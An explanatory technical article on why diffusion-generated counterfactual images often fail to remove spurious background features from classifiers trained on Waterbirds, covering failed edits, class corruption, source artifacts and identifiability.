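# How generated counterfactual images fail to remove spurious features from image classifiers

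## What generated counterfactuals are meant to do, and four ways they fail

An image classifier learns to label pictures from labeled examples. Most collections of examples contain *spurious features*, which are image properties that correlate with a class in the training data but do not define it. For example, photographs of cows mostly show grass, and photographs of camels mostly show sand. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows works well on ordinary photographs of them but fails on a cow at the beach.

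One remedy is to generate the missing photographs. A generative model (a model that outputs images) replaces the grass with sand, and the new picture is added to the training set, still labeled "cow". This picture is a *generated counterfactual*, an image generated to show the same class with a different value of the spurious feature. With enough of them, the background no longer predicts the label, and the classifier has to use the animal. In practice, the classifier often still depends on the spurious feature, and the reasons are easiest to see in a dataset of birds.

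### Waterbirds and landbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The class is either waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or landbird, such as a sparrow. The background is the spurious feature. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird's beak, plumage and feet are the *class-relevant content*, the part of the image that makes its label correct. Images that follow the training correlation are *aligned*, and images that break it are *conflicting*.

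Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that ignored the bird altogether and used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, which is 95%. It would get every conflicting image wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*. They sort the test images into four groups by class $y$ and background $a$, compute the accuracy in each group, and take the lowest:

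$$\text{WGA} = \min_{y,\,a} \; P(\text{prediction} = y \mid \text{class } y, \text{ background } a)$$

The background-only classifier scores zero on this measure. To measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the test set. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy, with groups weighted by their training share, and 60.0% on the worst group. It had fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it did not generalize well to new images of waterbirds on land.

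The 60.0% figure depends on the experimental set-up. Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9% for ordinary training under theirs, and 33.4% when they removed the conflicting images from the training set. A gain of a few points over "ordinary training" therefore means little unless both numbers come from the same set-up. Some labels also seem to be wrong. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled "waterbird" are landbirds.

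### Why ordinary training learns the background

Ordinary training lowers the network's average error on the training images without distinguishing features of the bird from features of the background. Both help on most images, so a lot depends on which the network learns first, and on Waterbirds it learns the background first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked a network's average outputs during training for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The outputs driven by the background converged much faster. This preference for simpler features is usually called *simplicity bias*.

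Fazla and Hashemi also prove, for a simplified model of training, that the spurious feature dominates early on if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious feature and the class-relevant content, and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned images. The factor $2\alpha - 1$ has a simple reading. Aligned images push the network toward using the background, conflicting images push it away, and the difference between the two shares is $\alpha - (1-\alpha)$. All images push it toward using the bird. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the factor is 0.9, so the background wins the early phase whenever it is more than about 1.1 times as strong a cue as the bird.

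It is less clear whether the network learns the true rule later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network on artificial data where the true rule combines two inputs and the shortcut needs only one. The network learned the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it classified the aligned examples with confidence, learning slowed and the true rule stayed suppressed. The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink toward zero as the dimension of the data grows. For a fixed share, the evidence is only preliminary, but it suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule and also keeps the shortcut. Waterbirds has a fixed share of 5%, and a worst-group accuracy of 60% rather than 0% looks more like the fixed-share case.

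The inequality also shows why generated counterfactuals are appealing. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the background does not influence the classifier, however strong a cue it is. Reaching that value on Waterbirds without taking new photographs requires generating 3,314 images of landbirds on water and 1,001 of waterbirds on land.

### Three ways to make the missing images

Most of these generators are *diffusion models*, networks trained to remove noise from images a little at a time. They turn pure noise into a new image, guided by a text prompt.

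A diffusion model can also start from an existing picture. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an image, stops partway, and then uses the model to denoise it. The noise removes fine detail but leaves the coarse layout, so the model fills in new detail. Later editing methods guide the denoising with a prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird on a lake". *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) uses this technique to extend training sets.

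A different kind of editor follows a command such as "put the bird on a lake." In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained one on more than 450,000 generated examples. A language model took captions of real images and wrote an instruction and an edited caption for each, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced the before and after images. The editor therefore learned what to leave unchanged from generated pairs that matched only roughly. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) apply ready-made editors of this kind to biased datasets, including Waterbirds, and add the edited copies to the original data.

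The remaining form of editing uses a mask to keep the bird's pixels and repaint the rest. Roder and Schweighofer do a variant of this. A small detector, which needed hand-labeled patches from only 287 Waterbirds images, finds the bird. An inpainting model fills the hole left in the background, and the program then pastes a different bird onto the completed scene. The pasted bird comes from a real photograph, so it stays intact as long as the mask is accurate. If the mask is too loose, the program also pastes a rim of the lake that surrounded the bird.

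Unlike these methods, which all start from a real photograph, *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) generates images from a prompt alone. It fills in the template "A photo of {bias} {class}" and samples as many pictures as needed. There is no original to preserve, but the label is correct only if the generator drew what the prompt named.

The third route is a causal generator, as in the work of Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*. It treats an image $x$ as the output of a function, $x = f(\epsilon, pa)$. Here $pa$ stands for the labeled causes, say the kind of bird and the background, and $\epsilon$ for everything else about this particular picture, such as pose and light. Making a counterfactual takes three steps:

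1. Infer the hidden factors from the image: $\epsilon = f^{-1}(x, pa)$.
2. Change one cause, for instance the background from land to water, which gives $pa'$.
3. Regenerate the image with the old hidden factors: $x' = f(\epsilon, pa')$.

Researchers check such a generator in three ways. *Composition* measures how much the image differs from the original when they change nothing, and *reversibility* measures how much it differs after they make a change and then undo it. *Effectiveness* measures how well the generated image shows the attribute value they asked for, usually as judged by a trained predictor. The weak point is $f$, because the model has to learn it from training images, which in Waterbirds carry the 95% correlation.

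Two settings matter a great deal when editing with diffusion models. *Edit strength* is how much noise goes in before denoising begins: at zero the original comes back, and at the maximum nothing of it remains. The *guidance scale* $w$ sets how hard the prompt pulls. The model predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

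A higher guidance scale makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the scale rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Brooks and colleagues use a separate scale for faithfulness to the input image, and found that raising it makes the output follow the instruction less closely.

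### Four requirements and how each one breaks

Most obviously, the edit must change the spurious feature. If a photo of a sparrow in a bamboo forest is edited with a prompt for a lake, a low edit strength may produce the same forest with a bluish tint, or a lake with bamboo still behind the bird. The file is named "landbird on water", but it adds another landbird on land to the training set. The *edit success rate* is the share of edits that give the spurious feature its intended new value, and any rate below 100% leaves some of the correlation in the training set.

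A stronger edit removes the bamboo but may also change the sparrow. The edit has to preserve class-relevant features, and some of them, such as the beak, take up very few pixels. If the edit adds the lake but also gives the sparrow a flatter bill and grayish plumage, the label "landbird" becomes wrong or at least doubtful. This is *class corruption*. It could do a lot of damage on Waterbirds, because in a balanced training set the generated waterbirds on land would outnumber the real ones by about 18 to 1. The classifier would therefore be trained mostly on edited examples of waterbirds on land, including any changes the editor made to the birds.

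The change should also leave every other attribute as it was. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the ideal counterfactual for explaining a classifier as one that modifies a single concept. Generators often fall short of this. When told to alter a smile or hair, they may also change clothing or background, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). Similarly, if a causal generator were trained on Waterbirds itself, where pelicans appear almost only on water, setting a pelican's background to "land" might produce a forest with a pond in it, or a pelican with a smaller pouch to suit the forest. The generator would then reproduce the correlation it was supposed to break. A subtler version of this failure is *attribute amplification*, where an attribute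 nobody asked to change becomes more pronounced than in the original. For example, changing the light on a forest sparrow from noon to dusk might also make the forest denser.

In any single picture, water behind a pelican could come from an edit that changed too little or from the generator's learned association between pelicans and water. Increasing the edit strength helps in the first case but may make the second worse, because more of the picture then comes from the generator.

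Even a set of flawless-looking edits can fail, because generated images must not differ from real ones in a way that predicts the label. Generators leave *artifacts*, traces (visible or not) by which a model can tell their output from real images. Whether an image is real or generated is its *source*. Qraitem and colleagues use the birds to show how source can become a shortcut, and the training counts make their point concrete. (Waterbirds pictures are collages, but no generative model made them, so they count as real.)

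| Group | Real | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,314 | 3,498 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1,001 | 1,057 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0 | 1,057 |

The totals balance exactly, so background alone no longer predicts the class. But every generated image on water is a landbird, while 85% of the real images on water are waterbirds. A classifier that can detect artifacts could apply the old background rule to real images and the reverse rule to generated ones. It would then label 97.4% of this training set correctly without using any features of the birds. All images in deployment are real, so it would apply only the old background rule there.

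### What kinds of evidence there are

Given assumptions such as the group counts and an edit success rate, we can calculate or prove how much correlation a leftover background must preserve, and when source and background together must predict the class. This doesn't establish how often a given generator fails.

People or a vision-language model can compare each edited image with its original to find leftover backgrounds and class corruption. They miss invisible artifacts, however, and can easily miss a weak correlation across thousands of images. Attribute predictors, which are classifiers trained to recognize attributes such as the background or the kind of bird, scale better. They can detect both failed edits and unintended changes to other attributes. But a background predictor trained on Waterbirds may itself rely on the bird, which would make its predictions suspect on edited images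 that break the usual pairing of bird and background.

Reproduced correlations are easiest to identify when researchers put a known correlation into a generator's training data and check whether it appears in the generated images. To test for artifacts, researchers run controlled training experiments. They keep the content of the images as constant as possible, vary which classes or groups contain generated images, and measure whether the classifier has learned to tell generated images from real ones.

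Each of the four failures can lower worst-group accuracy on real test images, but a low score doesn't show which one occurred. A disappointing 70% could result from forests that were not removed, corrupted beaks, ponds that reappeared, or artifacts. A classifier can also score well when any of these problems is fairly common.

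## What calculation and proof establish

Arithmetic can show some of the problems with generated counterfactuals without training a network. The example here uses round numbers because they are easier to follow than the real Waterbirds counts. Suppose a training set has 1,000 landbirds and 1,000 waterbirds, with 950 aligned and 50 conflicting images in each class. An editor copies each image once and switches the copy's background to the opposite one but keeps the original label, so the training set grows to 4,000 images.

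If every edit works, each class has 1,000 images on land and 1,000 on water, and the background no longer predicts the class. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of balance is a good goal. It deals with classifiers of medical notes, where the caregiver's writing style correlates with the diagnosis. If every note is available in every caregiver's style, exactly as that caregiver would have written it, then as this enlarged collection grows, the average loss on it converges to the loss on data in which style and diagnosis are independent. If the correlation can change arbitrarily after training, no classifier has a better worst case than the one that does best on such independent data.

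The proof does not require the data to be text, but it does require that the input contain everything relevant to the label in a form the spurious feature does not affect, and that the counterfactuals be exact. The second requirement is the hard one for image editors to meet, so it is useful to calculate the effect of each kind of inexactness.

### Failed edits

Let $\alpha$ be the share of aligned images among the originals and $s$ the edit success rate. A copy is aligned in two cases: the original was aligned and the edit failed, or the original was conflicting and the edit worked. The copies therefore have an aligned share of $\alpha(1-s) + (1-\alpha)s$. Originals and copies are equally numerous, so the new aligned share is the average of the two:

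$$\alpha' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\alpha + \alpha(1-s) + (1-\alpha)s\right] = \alpha - s\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With equal classes, the correlation between class and background is $2\alpha - 1$, and after augmentation it is

$$2\alpha' - 1 = (2\alpha - 1)(1 - s).$$

The share of the correlation that remains equals the share of edits that fail. At $s = 0.7$, 1,270 of the 2,000 images in each class (63.5%) are aligned, and the correlation has dropped from 0.90 to 0.27.

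By Fazla and Hashemi's inequality, a value of 0.27 means that the background must be 3.7 times as strong a cue as the bird to dominate early training, up from 1.1 times before. That is a real improvement, but large areas of water and forest may well be that much easier to learn than a beak.

The same edits appear more effective when measured by *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022), another work on text, derives conditions under which counterfactual augmentation lowers the mutual information between a spurious signal and the label. In the bird example, mutual information falls from 0.71 bits to 0.05, a drop of more than 90%, while the correlation falls by 70%. Comparing two methods can therefore be misleading if they report different quantities.

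The formula assumes that edits fail equally often on aligned and conflicting images, and there is some reason to doubt this. Changing the background of an aligned landbird means producing a landbird on water, which may be a rare sight in the generator's training data too. Changing the background of a conflicting landbird puts it back on land, where the generator has seen many. If $s_A$ is the success rate on aligned originals and $s_C$ the rate on conflicting ones, the new aligned share is

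$$\alpha' = \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\alpha s_A - (1-\alpha)s_C\right].$$

The effect of unequal success rates for aligned and conflicting images depends on how researchers measured the overall rate. If they checked a random sample of all copies and found 70% success, the inequality can raise the correlation only slightly, because only 5% of the copies come from conflicting originals. Even if all 50 conflicting images in each class changed successfully and all 300 failures were aligned images, the aligned share would be 65% and the correlation 0.30. But suppose they checked equal numbers from each group and found 50% success on aligned images and 90% on conflicting ones. The average is again 70%, but the aligned share is 73.5% and the correlation 0.47.

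The formula holds only if a successful edit both adds the new background and removes the old one. Suppose every copy has the new background but keeps much of the old one, such as bamboo behind the lake. An inspector who checked only for water would record a 100% success rate for the landbirds. But all 2,000 copies, divided equally between the classes, would show both backgrounds, and only the originals would show just one. In the originals, the background still predicts the class 95% of the time. Training on the copies would somewhat encourage a network to learn about the birds, since nothing else separates the classes in those images, but it wouldn't discourage the network from using the background in images that show only one.

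### Corrupted birds

Now assume that every background changes completely, but that the editor turns 10% of the 950 landbirds it moves to water into waterbirds. This gives 95 images of waterbirds labeled "landbird". The "landbird on water" group has 1,000 images, 50 real and 950 generated, so 9.5% of its labels are wrong, compared with only 2.4% in the whole training set.

Random label errors at a rate of 2.4% would do fairly little damage. They would occur in both classes and on both backgrounds, and nothing in a picture would predict them, so the true class would remain the best guess for every picture. The 95 corrupted images are different because they all have the same background and are all mislabeled in the same direction.

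Of the 1,095 images that now show a waterbird on water, 95 (8.7%) are labeled "landbird". None of the 1,000 images that show a waterbird on land has that label. The background is therefore informative again, since it helps predict whether an image of a waterbird is mislabeled. Counting labels by group would not reveal this, because each of the four groups still has exactly 1,000 images.

At 8.7%, "waterbird" is still the best answer for a waterbird on water. That can change if the corrupted birds resemble one another. This is plausible, because a generator prompted for a lake will tend to draw birds typical of lakes. Suppose all 95 look like mallards, and the rest of the training set has 60 mallards on water. Then 95 of the 155 mallards on water, or 61%, are labeled "landbird", and a classifier that fits the data well will classify mallards on water as landbirds. Random errors at the same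 overall rate would have mislabeled one or two of the 60.

In this case, augmentation hurts the classifier's performance on waterbirds on water, an aligned group that it handled well before. Worst-group accuracy might not reflect the decline if some other group does worse.

### Source and background together

Suppose, finally, that the edits are perfect to the eye: every background changes, and every bird survives. A theorem of Qraitem and colleagues shows that a shortcut remains in the data anyway. Write $Y$ for the class, $B$ for the spurious feature and $G$ for the source, real or generated. Suppose there are two classes $y, y'$ and two feature values $b, b'$ for which

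$$P(b \mid y) > P(b' \mid y) \quad \text{and} \quad P(b' \mid y') > P(b \mid y').$$

Waterbirds meets this condition, since most landbirds are on land and most waterbirds are on water. Then, for every dataset that results from adding generated images to the real ones,

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y).$$

Someone who knows both an image's background and its source can predict its class better than someone who knows neither, no matter which generated images were added to the dataset.

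The augmented dataset still contains every real image. Of the 1,000 real images on water, 50 are landbirds, so $P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{water, real})$ is 0.05. The corresponding probability on land is 0.95. No number of generated images can change either figure, and because the two differ, they cannot both equal the overall share of landbirds.

The published proof is slightly longer and works by counting images. For background and source together to carry no information about the class, real images on land would have to make up the same fraction of landbird images as of waterbird images. There are 950 real images of landbirds on land and 50 of waterbirds on land, so the enlarged dataset would need 19 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. The same reasoning for real images on water requires 19 times as many waterbirds as landbirds. Adding generated images can meet one of these requirements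 but not both.

Qraitem and colleagues originally stated the theorem for any dataset in which class and spurious feature are statistically dependent. They later added the condition above, which their counting argument relies on but the conclusion doesn't need. If both classes appear mostly on land but landbirds do so more often, the probability of "landbird" in the real images still differs between land and water, and the short argument holds without changes.

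That argument also does not depend on the added images coming from a generator. New photographs of landbirds on lakes, taken with a different camera, would create the same problem if a network could recognize the camera. The theorem stops applying only if someone discards or reweights real images. Cutting the real set to 50 images per group would balance it but discard 1,800 of the 2,000 images. Qraitem and colleagues instead train on the two sources separately, first on generated images and then on real ones.

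The strength of the remaining shortcut depends heavily on which images are added. Three schemes are common. One fills up the rare groups, which here takes 900 generated landbirds on water and 900 generated waterbirds on land. Another adds a balanced generated set, here 450 images per group for the same total of 1,800. The third adds a swapped copy of every image, assuming every edit succeeds.

| Scheme | P(landbird \| water, real) | P(landbird \| water, generated) | P(landbird \| water) | Best accuracy from background alone | Best accuracy from background and source |
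|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill up rare groups | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 97.4% |
| Add a balanced set | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| One swapped copy per image | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 50% | 95% |

Filling up the rare groups with generated images leaves the strongest shortcut, as it did with the real Waterbirds counts. Adding swapped copies is nearly as bad, because the copies reverse the original correlation. The two correlations cancel out only if the network cannot tell the copies from the originals.

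In the balanced set, by contrast, the background is unrelated to the class among generated images. Recognizing an image's source therefore doesn't raise the best accuracy a network can reach without using the bird, but it does let the network tell when the background is predictive. The drawback is that much of the original correlation remains in the set as a whole. The aligned share is 73.7% and the correlation is 0.47, which a network can exploit without recognizing the source.

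The source shortcut weakens if a network recognizes the source only some of the time. Suppose it guesses the source correctly with probability $d$, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with class or background. When the generated images fill up the rare groups, the best accuracy without looking at the bird is then

$$\frac{50 + 1800\,d}{1900}.$$

This is 50% at $d = 0.5$ (pure guessing), 69% at $d = 0.7$, and 88% at $d = 0.9$. A fairly unreliable artifact can therefore produce a usable shortcut, but a generator whose images were indistinguishable from real ones would produce none.

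If only 70% of the swapped copies get a new background, $P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{water, generated})$ falls from 0.95 to 0.68, and the best accuracy from background and source falls from 95% to 81.5%. Failed edits weaken the source shortcut only because they restore some of the background's correlation with the label. Background alone now gives 63.5% accuracy.

Class corruption makes the bird a less accurate guide to the label, which favors the source shortcut. Of the 1,000 generated images on water, 950 are labeled landbird and 50 waterbird, but the editor has turned 95 of the landbirds into waterbirds without changing their labels. A network that classifies by the bird therefore agrees with the label on 905 images: 855 intact landbirds and 50 waterbirds. The rule "generated and on water means landbird" agrees on 950. The shortcut fits this part of the training set better than the bird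 does whenever the corruption rate exceeds 50 in 950, or 5.3%.

The theorem shows that the signal exists, but none of this establishes that a trained classifier uses the source. The signal matters only if a network can recognize the source. Qraitem and colleagues assume that real and generated images come from different distributions, but the difference may be too faint for a particular network to learn.

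Networks might also be slow to learn this shortcut. With swapped copies, neither the background nor the source (real or generated) predicts the label alone. The two together do, because a real image on land and a generated image on water are both landbirds. Simplicity bias, which delayed learning of the two-input rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's artificial data, could therefore favor the bird over the shortcut if the bird is easy enough for the network to learn. Arithmetic can't show whether this happens, so it has to be tested in training experiments.

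### What the data cannot determine

The calculations so far assume that there is a correct answer to how a picture would look with another background. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) call a counterfactual, such as the picture with another background, *identifiable* if every model that fits the available information gives the same result. They prove that labeled images alone are almost never enough to make it identifiable, and that adding a *causal diagram*, which records which attributes influence which, is not enough either.

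The running example is a collection of faces labeled for gender, age and gray hair, in which 40% of old people and 20% of young people have gray hair. The question is how likely a young man without gray hair would be to have it if he were old.

In a hypothetical group of 100 young men, 20 have gray hair, and 40 would have it if all 100 were old. If the 20 stayed gray with age, 20 of the other 80, or 25%, would turn gray. If the 20 oddly lost their gray hair, 40 of the other 80, or 50%, would turn gray. The photographs can't show which would happen, because nobody appears in the collection at both ages, so every value between 25% and 50% fits both the data and the diagram. Without the diagram, even 0% fits, because age and gray hair might have a common cause and no influence on each other.

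An editor that changes only the age also gives 0%, which is outside the range. Preserving every other attribute is therefore the wrong goal when the edited attribute influences some of them. This matters less for backgrounds than for age, but lakes produce reflections, so an image of a bird pasted onto a lake without one differs slightly from a real photograph.

The problem is worse for attributes without labels. Suppose half of the people in the collection smile, at any age. In one of Pan and Bareinboim's models, age has no influence on smiling. In another, changing a person's age always changes whether they smile. Both models produce the same photographs and fit the same diagram. Yet only the second model adds a smile when generating an older version of a serious young man.

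In theory, a bird's class stays the same when the background changes. If the diagram has no arrow from background to class, the probability that a landbird on land would still be a landbird on water is exactly 1, just as gender is certain to stay the same when age changes in the face example. But the data don't determine what happens to features without labels. If the landbirds on each background are half sparrows and half crows, a generator that turns every sparrow into a crow and every crow into a sparrow when it changes the background fits the data perfectly.

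The sparrow-crow generator would do no harm to a classifier trained on its copies. The average loss that Feder and colleagues analyze depends on the whole collection of generated landbirds on water, not on which original each came from. Half of that collection is sparrows and half is crows, as it should be, and the labels are right. Non-identifiability is a weaker objection to augmentation than it first appears, because training needs only realistic landbirds on water in the right proportions, not the true counterfactual of each picture. The generator would still be useless for explaining a classifier's decision about one particular sparrow, because it changes the bird along with the background.

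The sparrow-crow generator is a stronger objection to the usual tests of causal generators, because it passes all three. It returns the original image when nothing changes, so it passes the composition test. Changing the background twice brings the sparrow back, so it passes the reversibility test. The new background is always correct, so its effectiveness is perfect. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which builds a causal editor on top of a text-to-image diffusion model, reports better reversibility than an earlier method but states that this does not guarantee identifiability. Its editor recovers the hidden factors by running the denoising process backwards, which is only approximate. The paper calls exact identifiability for editors of this kind "an open challenge".

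On real images, researchers usually have no true counterfactual to compare with. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a study of medical images, starts with artificial digits, where the process behind the data is known, but has to use a proxy for real scans. After one attribute is edited, a trained predictor estimates the attributes that should change in response, and the study checks whether their values fit the new value of the edited one. This can catch a missing effect, but it relies on correlations in the same data that did not determine the counterfactual.

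### What it takes to get an answer

Pan and Bareinboim weaken the requirement. The user names a *care set*, the attributes that must be correct, and the method aims to keep their probabilities within the range that the data and the diagram allow. They prove that any model achieves this if it is consistent with the diagram and exactly reproduces the observed distribution of labels and images.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The diagram has to be correct, including its marks for hidden common causes. Every attribute in the care set needs a label, has to take a finite number of values, and must be readable from the image without error. The model also has to fit the observed distribution perfectly, which no finite dataset can ensure. The guarantee doesn't cover attributes outside the care set. For Waterbirds, a care set of class and background would rule out class corruption in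 principle, but the method could still alter a beak in any way that left the bird a landbird.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, add assumptions until the counterfactual is unique. An invertible causal generator $x = f(\epsilon, pa)$ assigns each image exactly one set of hidden factors $\epsilon$, but this does not make the counterfactual unique. Suppose the hidden factors follow a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction. A generator could rotate them by some angle for water and not for land. It would remain invertible and produce the same overall collection of images, but it would give each bird the pose and lighting of a different one.

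To exclude such rotations, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues require $f$ to be *monotone* in the hidden factors:

$$\langle f(\epsilon_1, pa) - f(\epsilon_2, pa),\; \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2 \rangle \geq 0$$

With a single hidden factor, this assumption means that an edit preserves rank. If the factor is size, the third-largest bird on land is still the third-largest after all the birds are moved to water. With many hidden factors, the assumption is a generalization of rank preservation. The result also requires that the distributions be smooth in a technical sense and that the hidden factors be independent of the labeled causes. Under these conditions, the data determine a single counterfactual for each image.

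This doesn't contradict Pan and Bareinboim, who assume neither monotonicity nor the absence of hidden common causes. But the data cannot confirm that $f$ is monotone, since non-monotone models fit equally well. It is also doubtful that the hidden factors in ordinary photographs are independent of the labeled causes. Pictures taken over a lake tend to have more glare and longer distances than those taken in a forest, so if "water" is labeled and glare is not, a hidden factor is related to a labeled cause.

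### Fifty pictures of landbirds on water

The identifiability results hold even with unlimited data. A strong correlation adds a practical problem because it leaves few examples of the images the generator is supposed to produce.

Feder and colleagues give two conditions for estimating the right counterfactuals from observed data. Once the recorded background information is taken into account, it must make no difference who happened to write a note, and every relevant combination must occur. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes the reading down, while another rarely does. A model that rewrites notes in the first caregiver's style may invent blood pressure readings, because in the data they look like part of the style. A bird image generator could make a similar mistake by treating ponds, or webbed feet,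 as part of what "water" means. Feder and colleagues supply the missing context as extra input, such as the patient's recorded vital signs. For images, a species label might provide that context, if the dataset has one.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes a linear model whose inputs are a robust feature and a spurious one. Both features relate to the label in much the same way in the original data, so a model trained only on this data cannot learn which one is spurious. Counterfactuals are meant to supply that information from outside the data, but a generator trained on the same data does not have it.

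Training may even favor a generator that keeps the correlation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) considers models that represent each attribute, such as body height or foot size, by its own independent variable. These models assign probability to combinations that rarely occur, like tall people with tiny feet. The paper proves that when attributes correlate in the data, a model of this kind cannot reach the best possible likelihood, so training for likelihood favors a model whose variables mix the attributes. In the bird example, a generator that chose class and background independently would make half of its images conflicting, compared with 5% in the data, which would lower its log-likelihood by 0.71 bits per image. This loss equals the mutual information between class and background, so it grows as the correlation strengthens, which is also when counterfactuals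 are most needed.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about quantity in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*. They measure *confounding*, the dependence that common causes create between two attributes, and show that in their setting it equals twice the attributes' mutual information. For the birds, confounding is 1.43 bits out of a possible 2. Their generator learns to change an attribute by translating between two sets of images that differ in it. To learn how landbirds look on water, it would have 950 images of landbirds on land and 50 of landbirds on water.

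Fifty conflicting images per class may be enough for a generator to learn from, but at an aligned share of 99.5%, each class has only 5 per 1,000. If half of all landbirds have some attribute, such as facing left, the chance that all five landbirds on water have it or all five lack it is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. Among 100 independent attributes like this, about six will be the same in all five pictures by coincidence, and those pictures give no way to distinguish these six from the water. The generator could instead learn what water looks like from the 995 waterbirds on water, but every one of those pictures also contains a waterbird. At 100% there are no landbirds on water, so whatever the generator draws for that combination comes from its architecture or from other training data.

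An off-the-shelf image editor is trained on other data, usually a lot of it. This helps only if landbirds on water are less rare in that data. The same reasoning then applies to the editor's training data, whose share of aligned images is generally unknown.

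## What inspection of edited images finds

The calculations above used assumed values for the edit success rate and the corruption rate. Estimating these rates requires people or automatic judges to compare edited images with the originals. Dunlap and colleagues did this in 2023 while developing ALIA, their method for extending a training set. ALIA captions the training images, and GPT-4 (a language model) condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "near a lake in a field". An image editor then changes the training images to show the animals in each setting.

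The bad edits fell into three categories. In a *total failure*, the edited image is vastly different from the original. In an *identity failure*, the two are nearly the same, so the old background remains. The remaining bad edits showed *class corruption*.

Edit strength largely determines which of these occurs, since weak edits tend to leave the background in place and strong ones tend to alter the animal. ALIA's appendix shows this in wildlife camera photographs edited at strengths from 0.1 to 0.9. Similarly, a higher guidance scale makes the requested water more obvious but may also corrupt the animal. In an example from *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (Michaeli and Fried, 2024), an airplane barely changed at a strength of 0.5 but gained an engine it should not have had at 0.75.

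Some combinations of editor and dataset may have no good setting. On Waterbirds, adding noise and denoising with a prompt worked so poorly that Dunlap and colleagues switched to InstructPix2Pix, although they list an edit strength of only 0.3 for the noising method. In every sample in the appendix, the bird is badly corrupted or gone, possibly because Waterbirds pictures are collages, which look unlike most of the model's training images. InstructPix2Pix did badly on the wildlife photographs, where it often gave animals an airbrushed look or erased most of the original content.

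Dunlap and colleagues chose their settings by eye. They tried five values each of edit strength and guidance, and looked at 40 edits, four for each of ten images. A sample of this size reveals gross failures but can miss rarer ones. If 5% of edits corrupt the bird, 40 independent edits would include no such case about 13% of the time, and four edits of the same photograph are not independent. According to the appendix, pronounced edits led to better classifiers than subtle ones because filtering removed much of the damage.

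### Filtering with a biased classifier

ALIA's *semantic filter* uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text describes an image. For bird pictures, the candidate texts are "a photo of a bird" and several alternatives, such as "a photo of an object" and "a photo of a scene". If one of the alternatives fits best, ALIA discards the image. This removes images that no longer look like a bird, but an image in which a sparrow has turned into a duck can still pass, and the filter doesn't check the background.

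To catch the other two categories, ALIA adds a *confidence filter*:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. For each class $y$, average the classifier's confidence in the correct label over the training images of that class. This average is the threshold $t_y$.
3. Run the classifier on an edited image and record the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and the confidence in it.
4. Discard the image if the confidence is at least $t_{\hat{y}}$.

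High classifier confidence suggests that the edit changed very little if the prediction matches the label, or that the animal now looks like another class if it doesn't. The images that remain are those the classifier predicts with low confidence.

This reasoning assumes that the classifier recognizes animals, but a classifier trained on the original images may have learned the background instead. That risk is the reason for augmenting the data. The classifier could confidently label an intact sparrow on a lake "waterbird", and the filter would discard the kind of picture the training set needs most.

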